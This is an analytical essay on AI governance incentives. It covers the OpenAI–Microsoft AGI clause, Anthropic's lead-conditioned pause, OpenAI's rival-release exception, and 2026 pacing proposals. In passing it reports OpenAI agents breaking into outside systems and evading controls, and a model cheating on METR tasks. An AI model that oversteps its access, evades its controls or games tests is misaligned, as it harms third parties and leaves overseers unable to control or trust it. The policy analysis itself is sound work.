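By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its business and needed Microsoft's consent. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reported that OpenAI could lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. Microsoft used this leverage to change the clause. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made.

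The new terms also reduced what a declaration could achieve. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Three things still depended on AGI:

- OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, which would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first.
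- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to hosting its API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

OpenAI therefore still gained from an early declaration. The payments were 20 percent of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so OpenAI would keep an extra $2 billion of every $10 billion in revenue it earned after verification. Microsoft's interest in delay was somewhat weaker than these figures suggest, because it now held about 27 percent of OpenAI. If each dollar OpenAI saved raised its value by a dollar, Microsoft's stake would gain about 27 cents. A declaration would also have lifted limits on the computing power Microsoft could use when building AGI with OpenAI's technology, but Microsoft probably still preferred a late declaration.

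The panel was the main obstacle to a false declaration of AGI. The Decoder objected that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. That is a little unfair to the panel, which could have refused to confirm a declaration. But its independence would have depended on who chose its members, what evidence they saw and how they interpreted the definition of AGI, and the companies did not disclose these details.

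The published terms also included no penalty for a declaration that the panel rejected, and no limit on trying again. In the earlier bluffing formula, *K* would have consisted only of embarrassment and damage to the partnership. If the panel wrongly approved a premature declaration one time in ten, and judged each new attempt afresh, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. This overstates the danger, because a real panel would remember its earlier decisions, but a fee for failed declarations or a waiting period between attempts would have been a simple safeguard.

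The panel would have acted only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could have caught OpenAI feigning proximity to AGI but could not have investigated whether OpenAI was concealing a system that already qualified. This suited the contract, which gave OpenAI little reason to hide AGI. A pledge that rewards concealment would need a panel that can open an inquiry itself.

### A larger prize in February 2026

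On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The companies did not reveal the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the reported profit test still applied.

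The incentives had the same direction as in October, and the panel was still an obstacle to a false declaration, but the Amazon deal probably made an early declaration more valuable to OpenAI. The joint statement confirmed that Microsoft would receive a share of revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, and that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would remain the only host of certain OpenAI APIs, even for work done with Amazon. The more business OpenAI did with Amazon, the more it stood to gain from ending both arrangements. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

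### The end of the payoff in April 2026

Two months later the companies removed the link. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider.

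Willison and Directions on Microsoft both concluded that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. This is the natural reading, although the companies did not mention Microsoft's separate rights to research methods, which under the October terms could have ended early if the panel verified AGI. As far as the published terms show, neither company now gains from an early or late declaration of AGI, so no safeguard against a false one is needed.

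A fixed end date could help either side, depending on when the panel would have verified AGI. In an example with payments of 10 a year from 2026 and no cap, OpenAI pays 50 under the new terms. Under the old terms, it would have paid 20 if the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, and 80 if verification had come at the end of 2033, in which case the new terms save it 30. A company certain of satisfying the panel soon would therefore want a lot in return for the change. OpenAI's agreement to the change doesn't show that it privately doubted its own forecasts, because the cap is secret and the freedom to use other clouds may have been worth more than the payments.

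### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left others to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes this exchange from The New Stack, a technology site. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

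The timing alone does not show that OpenAI made the claim because the contract no longer attached consequences to it. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, counted 129 days between the April amendment and the briefing, but its author conceded that the sequence of dates does not establish a motive.

The inference has some merit. While the clause was in force, a remark like Brockman's could have alarmed Microsoft or come up later in a dispute about whether OpenAI had declared AGI, but after April it carried neither risk. Brockman's reference to the contract shows that he knew of the change, although he was answering a question about a formal declaration, so the contract was an obvious thing to mention.

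But the old contract rewarded a successful formal declaration of AGI, so if OpenAI had been willing to make the claim for money, it had more reason to do so before the April amendment than after. The inference works only if the risk of speaking loosely about AGI had previously outweighed the chance of a payoff. This is plausible, since a casual remark would not have satisfied the panel but could still have caused trouble with Microsoft.

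Brockman was also optimistic in public before the amendment. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz, he said of text-based models that "it is going to go to AGI". The remark shows that he was not avoiding the subject, but a forecast would not have triggered the clause, so it is only weak evidence that he would have announced AGI's arrival with the clause still in place.

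The release of Astra explains the timing better than the amendment does. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher said at the briefing that Astra improved more on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, than Sol had on earlier models. On AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, Astra scored 41.4 percent and Sol 13.3 percent. Someone at OpenAI could have sincerely concluded from such results that the company had passed the AGI threshold.

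The evidence OpenAI published did not establish that Astra met the Charter's definition. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, but only 62.7 percent under the standard conditions that allow a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks, GDPval, covers 44 occupations and is closer to the Charter's definition than any puzzle. Tech Trenches found no GDPval score in the announcement or the accompanying safety report. The omission does not prove that the score was low, and even a high score would not have proved that Astra was AGI, but a panel would presumably have asked for the score.

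Brockman may also have changed his mind about what "AGI" means. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it had not worked out that way. He said the threshold might be the previous model, Astra or the next one. Someone who thinks of AGI as a period without a clear start can announce an "era" without claiming that any particular system passes a test.

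Ordinary marketing is another explanation. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week, and OpenAI had confirmed in June that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. But Altman had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" only days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. If OpenAI had been waiting for the contract to change so that it could claim AGI, one would expect its chief executive to have made the claim too, and its launch materials to have included it.

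The amendment probably made it easier for Brockman to make the remark, but nothing public shows that it caused the remark or that he disbelieved what he said. Internal advice from before and after 27 April on how staff should discuss AGI would be much better evidence than the timing of the remark.

Brockman could make his remark with little consequence, since it triggered no payment and no panel checked it. Removing the Microsoft payoff took away one reason to exaggerate but left others, such as attracting investors and avoiding the stop-and-assist clause. Another contract may still pay for AGI. *The $35 billion on five days' notice* reported that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment would fall due if OpenAI either filed to go public or reached a milestone that Amazon had redacted. Several outlets guessed that the milestone was AGI. Altman replied, "We're not doing new deals that stop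 when AGI gets reached." Read literally, this does not rule out a payment triggered by reaching AGI. No public evidence identifies the milestone.

### What the two remedies cost

The October panel and the April amendment were different remedies for the same problem. The first put an outside verifier between the declaration and the payoff, and the second removed the payoff. Both came as part of larger bargains, so it is impossible to put a separate price on either. The main concessions were:

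| Agreement | What OpenAI gave up | What Microsoft gave up |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: outside verifier | The power to decide alone that it had reached AGI; a licence that excluded AGI; $250 billion in commitments to buy Azure services | First refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power; rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware |
| April 2026: payoff removed | The chance to end its payments early by reaching AGI; the revenue share that Microsoft had been paying it | Its exclusive licence; exclusive hosting of OpenAI's APIs; uncapped payments |

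The expert panel kept the contract tied to AGI, but both companies risked an expensive mistake by outsiders. OpenAI could have built AGI and failed to convince the panel, and Microsoft could have lost its payments if the panel had approved a declaration prematurely. The panel was part of the contract for only six months, and OpenAI is not publicly known to have submitted a declaration to it, so the panel's history provides no evidence about whether experts can reliably judge such a claim.

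Removing the payoff in April was more thorough, because the payments no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. It also removed what remained of a protection. The 2019 licence had kept AGI out of Microsoft's commercial control, which made sense for a nonprofit that wanted AGI to benefit everyone, but the October terms had already given Microsoft rights to models built after AGI. People outside the two companies who might have benefited from the original restriction were not represented in the negotiations.

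Microsoft and OpenAI could use the second remedy, ending the payments on a calendar date instead of at AGI, because they were mostly dividing money. A calendar date would not work for a promise to halt when a rival comes close to AGI, because the timing of the halt would then be unrelated to the danger.

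## Safety promises that apply only while a developer is ahead

Anthropic has promised that while it is well ahead of its rivals, it will delay its most powerful models until it can make a strong case that they are safe. OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system with weaker ones, though it has made no promise about its own lead. Each company judges for itself whether its condition has been met. Anthropic can therefore avoid a costly delay by understating its lead, and OpenAI can avoid costly safeguards by exaggerating how dangerous or poorly protected a rival's system is.

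### Anthropic's lead-conditioned pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy (February 2026) turned the strictest safety standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. News reports were therefore accurate in saying that Anthropic no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead.

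The remaining commitment is headed "Anthropic in the lead". It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then produce a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy does not quantify "soon" or "significant", or explain what counts as clear evidence.

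Anthropic needs clear evidence to start a pause, but can end one as soon as it no longer believes that its lead is significant. Uncertainty therefore favours development over pausing in both cases.

Another commitment applies when every rival that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that its own risks are under control. Anthropic must then match those rivals' safety, and delay until it does. But neither commitment applies if even one careless lab seems close to such a model, because Anthropic then lacks a clear lead and its close rivals are not all careful. Overstating one careless lab's progress would therefore free Anthropic from every delay the policy requires. A third commitment, to try to match any better safeguard that a competitor has shown to be practical, does not require a delay.

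Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in what appears to be its latest version, 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, keeps the wording of the lead commitment but defines "highly capable" differently. Version 3.0 required a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. This milestone is narrower than AGI because it concerns only AI research, but a lab that reached it would probably be close to AGI too.

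### OpenAI's exception for a rival's release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards its most capable models need. When OpenAI updated it in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
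- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

A rival can trigger this exception whether it is ahead of OpenAI or behind, but only by releasing a system. Rumours about an unreleased model are not enough, so the trigger is much easier to check than Anthropic's. People could still dispute whether the system is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable. Developers have good reason to keep some safeguards secret from attackers, so a well-protected system may look poorly protected from outside.

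Relaxing a requirement could save a developer a lot of money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power they need. If a rival released a similar model without such monitoring, OpenAI would have a strong financial reason to conclude that the exception applied. So far, however, OpenAI has made the monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs.

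OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, still classified the company's new model under the framework and linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the exception is presumably still in force.

### Who gains from which belief

Under the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI has to judge how close a rival is to AGI. Under its own policy, Anthropic has to judge itself as well, so it is both the pledger and a reporting lab. It could avoid a pause by concluding that its model falls just short of "highly capable", which would conceal its own proximity, or by concluding that a rival will soon have a highly capable model too.

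Both judgements leave a lot of room for honest disagreement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The doubling in the policy refers to progress in AI capabilities as a whole, compared with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much to research, so someone could accept METR's estimate and still honestly deny that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

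Rivals' boasts also matter more here than they usually would. Suppose that "clear evidence" means a chance below 10 percent that any rival will soon have a highly capable model, and that Anthropic puts the chance at 8 percent. A rival then announces that it is on the verge of a breakthrough. A lab can easily say this when it isn't true, so suppose that labs that are close make such announcements only 1.5 times as often as labs that are not. The chance rises to about 11.5 percent, and Anthropic no longer has to pause. Anthropic would have little reason to question the boast, because believing it lets the company avoid a pause.

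A lab that trails Anthropic would like Anthropic to pause so that it can catch up, and it can prolong the pause by seeming further behind than it is. The lead-conditioned pause therefore gives a rival a reason to conceal its proximity to AGI, whereas the stop-and-assist clause gives it a reason to feign proximity. A rival that wants everyone to slow down has even more reason to understate its progress. If it exaggerates its progress to impress investors, it releases Anthropic from its pause and may then have to speed up to keep pace.

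Anthropic also has reasons to exaggerate its lead. It sells its models to customers who want the best ones, and it has been a listed company since November 2026. These incentives could partly offset its motive to understate its lead, or prompt it to describe the lead differently to different audiences. There is no public evidence that it has misstated its lead to avoid a pause.

### A six-month example

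Suppose a developer has promised to pause while its lead is more than six months. Its released models are nine months ahead of its closest rival's, but the rival may have an unreleased model that narrows the gap to three months. The developer's analysts therefore honestly estimate that the lead is between three and nine months.

| Figure the developer uses | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 months | No pause |
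| 6 months | No pause, though a promise worded "at least six months" would require one |
| 9 months | A pause of up to three months |

In the last row, the rival is assumed to keep working at the same speed while the developer pauses, so the lead shrinks by a month every month and falls to six months after three months. The pause would be shorter if the developer finished its safety work sooner.

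A developer that wants to avoid the pause can cite only the low end of the estimated range and write that its lead "may be as little as three months". The statement is true and the developer's analysts would agree with it, so an investigator looking for false statements would find none.

The burden of proof can have the same effect. Suppose a developer estimates that its lead falls within a six-month range, with every value equally likely. If it must pause only when it is 90 percent sure its lead is above six months, it has to pause only if the middle of that range is at least 8.4 months. If it must pause unless it is 90 percent sure its lead is below six months, it has to pause whenever the middle is above 3.6 months. A developer whose best estimate is six months would have to pause under the second rule but not the first. Anthropic's requirement of clear evidence that no rival is close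 resembles the first, more lenient rule.

A developer that gives an honest range of estimates could still reveal that it is choosing figures to suit its purpose. If it used nine months to persuade investors and three months to decide about a pause, both figures would be defensible, but the switch between them would be hard to explain.

### The case for not pausing alone

Anthropic defends its policy by arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

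In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change writes that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The author concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Critics reply that if Anthropic had meant the promise to be conditional, it could have written the condition into the promise from the start.

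In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, say they think being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company will not keep. But they note that the new system still relies largely on what Anthropic reports about itself, and that other developers may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Fortune (2025) reported similar unease about OpenAI's competitor clause when it appeared.

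The argument against pausing alone also depends on how rivals would react. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices more strongly when it leads, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi gives this acceleration more weight in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic induces others to race by racing ahead itself. If rivals are hurrying partly to keep up with Anthropic, some of them would slow down when it did, and Anthropic would lose less by pausing alone than it fears. If they are hurrying for their own reasons, the argument against pausing alone is much stronger.

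Even if Anthropic is right about unilateral pauses, its argument justifies making the promise conditional on a lead, but not leaving the size of that lead undefined or letting Anthropic alone decide whether it has one.

The lack of a number defining a "significant" lead could matter more than any dishonesty. In November 2026, WPXI reported Amodei's view that the American AI companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If "significant" meant six months, an honest developer would hardly ever have to pause, because some American rival would nearly always be closer than that. If it meant six weeks, the leading developer might have to pause often.

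Amodei gave these figures while explaining that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He described the delay as proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. Since version 3.1, the policy has explicitly stated that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will delay training for safety when its policy leaves the choice open, so it would be wrong to assume that it will always choose the most convenient estimate.

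Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. It still holds that Anthropic did move something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk raises the penalty for a false report in the earlier bluffing formula. It could also make Anthropic's statements to investors about its competitors a useful check on its safety reports.

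### What the companies must disclose

OpenAI's safeguards apply by default, so it can avoid them only by publicly acknowledging that it is adjusting its requirements. Anthropic's pause, by contrast, begins only if Anthropic finds that the conditions hold. If it decides that they do not, the policy does not require it to announce that it considered the question.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it judges that AI is imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk that other developers already pose, it must set out what it knows about how its current and future models compare with competitors'. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. These rules would force someone to write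 down an estimate of how Anthropic compares with its competitors and defend it to people who could object. But they do not require a figure in months or a range, and Anthropic may redact parts of the public version to protect trade secrets or public safety.

Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and is redacted so heavily that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, would see an almost complete report and could publish their disagreements. They might well notice if Anthropic had used the low end of a range. But if Anthropic had avoided the pause by deciding that its model was not highly capable, that decision would also remove the review requirement. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review even when none is required. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions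 a check of whether it has followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right.

Employees may be more likely than reviewers to notice a convenient estimate. At least 200 of them receive the complete Risk Report, and some will know what lead the company assumes in its product plans. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance received the complete report, so a smaller share of employees now sees it.

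Neither reviewers nor employees can see a rival's unreleased models, so they cannot know how large a developer's lead is. The rival will sometimes reveal it later by releasing a comparable model. One low estimate would be little evidence that the developer was deliberately understating its lead, but a series of them could show that it was. If the developer always reported the middle of its honest range, its estimates should turn out too low about half the time. The chance that at least nine out of ten independent estimates were too low would then be only about 1 percent. Anthropic could build such a record by including an estimate of its lead in every Risk Report. Ten reports would take between two and a half and five years, though, and errors in successive estimates would probably not be independent.

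Outsiders would know from OpenAI's public acknowledgement when to start asking questions, and they could test the rival's released system themselves. But OpenAI did not promise to have its judgement independently confirmed. The Decoder reported in 2025 that an internal advisory group makes recommendations under the framework and that OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside organisations examine its work from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring as the subjects. The assessors could help check how protective OpenAI's safeguards are, but they would need access to a rival to confirm that its safeguards are weaker. METR, one of the assessors, has also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. If both companies agreed, METR could compare them better than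 either can alone.

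## The 2026 proposals for a mutual slowdown and the labs' own progress figures

A pause that applies only to a clear leader does little in a close race, so in 2026 AI companies began to talk about slowing down together. They call this *pacing*, which means holding the growth of AI capabilities to a rate that safety work can match. Most of the offers depended on what rivals or governments would do. The companies also published figures on how far AI had automated their own research, but even an honest company has a lot of choice in how close to AGI such figures make it appear.

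### Who offered what

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei thought he and Hassabis could agree on a slower pace between themselves, but that competition from China prevented it.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodei and Pachocki both signed, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. The signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement does not commit anyone to slowing down.

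On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is for each company to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its internal work. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did. The second is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This requires the other companies' participation and, for some kinds of coordination, government support. The third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

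Amodei also set a limit on the second step. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The acceptable slowdown therefore depends on an uncertain estimate of that lead. Chinese labs could prolong the slowdown by seeming further behind than they are, and an American company that disliked the slowdown could argue that the Chinese labs were closer than they looked.

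The replies came within hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

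Altman and Musk both used "slowing down" in a weak sense. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quoted Altman as saying that progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone, so the company could claim to meet this standard at almost any speed. Musk's version would hide progress without reducing it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported his view that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

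By early December 2026, the companies had begun to carry out the promises they could keep alone:

| Proposal | What it depends on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Nothing | METR has had employee-like access since October |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Nothing | Pilot with four outside assessors |
| 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones | Nothing, but Anthropic calls it an experiment | Announced on 30 November |
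| Shared limits among companies in democracies | Other companies and government support | No public agreement |
| A slowdown that includes China | Agreement between governments, and a way to verify it | A US–China hotline for AI incidents, but no public agreement to slow down |

The 14-day wait is the only numerical speed limit among them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* contrasts it with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. Even on what he considers the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, the waits would total 12 weeks. They would probably delay Anthropic by less than that, because its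 researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

### What each lab would gain

Suppose a leading lab is six months ahead of a follower, measured in progress at full speed, and both agree to work at half speed for a year. If both comply, the lead is still six months of full-speed progress, but the follower now needs a year at half speed to cover it. The lead grows to 12 months if only the follower complies and disappears if only the leader does.

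The leader therefore benefits from a slowdown that everyone observes, and benefits more if it secretly keeps going. Before the agreement, it might want to seem close to AGI, because a frightened industry is more likely to agree. Afterwards, it might want to seem further away so that nobody suspects it of cheating. If a lab's public figures suddenly showed less progress once a slowdown began, that would warrant some extra scrutiny, although an honest lab's progress would slow too.

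A follower gains nothing from an equal slowdown, which only keeps it behind for longer. It gains if the leaders slow down more than it does, and alarming claims could bring that about. It might exaggerate how dangerous the leaders' models are, or hint that its own research is also about to run out of control, to convince the leaders that restraint is urgent. But the leaders might respond to the hint by speeding up, which would leave the follower worse off than if it had kept quiet.

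The September replies fit the leader's incentive better than the follower's. Alberto judges in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. Those two companies made the most specific promises, while Meta showed little enthusiasm for an industry-wide slowdown. This is weak evidence that the incentive shaped the replies, because a sincere developer would also worry more if it had seen the most powerful models.

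### Whether the callers mean it

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call was an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar complaint in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. He argued that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers.

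Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few labs from one country would agree among themselves how fast the technology should advance. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere might have to accept limits that its larger competitors had negotiated. But his concern is reasonable, because Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly on the grounds that developers would not have to sacrifice commercial advantage, and by the arithmetic above, such pacing keeps a leader ahead for longer.

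Others have suspected marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, but Tech Trenches concedes that index funds, which had to buy the stock that day, may have caused some of the rise.

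The companies' sacrifices are the best evidence against a purely commercial motive. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic has also delayed the general release of new frontier models, and says that its training delay allowed it to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are Anthropic's own accounts, but a company that wanted only publicity could have published the essay without delaying training or releases.

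OpenAI's pauses were larger in some ways. In August it stopped part of its reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. In September it stopped other training and tool use for its most capable models and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman also ruled out a public offering in 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do. However, OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems and evaded its controls, so it would have had good reason to stop and repair its safeguards even if it had no interest in a mutual slowdown.

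Sacks's dare is a fair test, and Anthropic has partly met it by delaying training when no incident had forced it to. Google is harder to judge. Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay, yet according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have finished training them before September, and outsiders do not know whether it has slowed work on their successors.

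### Choosing among true figures

Once a slowdown depends on how close the labs are to AGI, each lab has to report its own progress, and it can often choose among several accurate descriptions. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Claude still worked under human supervision. Anthropic's Risk Report from the same month found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

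These two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger. A company could accurately quote the first finding to seem close to automating its research, or the second to seem far from it.

OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct its work. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The claim may well be true, since interns also need help, but OpenAI chose both the definition and the test.

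Even an outside measurement can leave a lab with a choice of figures. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes 50% of the time. METR estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months, which is roughly the recent rate. METR did not consider the estimates robust, but a lab could quote one without that warning.

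For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models.

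| Measure | To seem close to AGI | To seem distant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores, compared with its earlier rate | 1.9 times, or 2.9 with the most favourable method | 1.4 times, or 1.1 with the least favourable method |
| Work led by Claude at Anthropic | 26 percent, from under 1 percent six months earlier | People still lead about three quarters of the work |
| OpenAI's research system | It has reached "intern" level | More than half of its successful longer tasks needed human help |
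| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | More than 270 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Productivity that Anthropic staff reported | 12 times as high with AI | METR considers these answers very weak evidence |

The figure in the last row accurately reports what employees said, but it is a poor measure of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that employees put little effort into answering the informal Slack polls behind it, and that one person's gain in productivity does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A lab that told investors its staff were 12 times as productive would be repeating the staff's answers, but would still give most investors a false impression.

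The measured acceleration also depends on whether a lab's unreleased models are counted. A report accompanying Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The public evidence would become even less informative if labs continued research but held back releases, as in the kind of slowdown Musk described.

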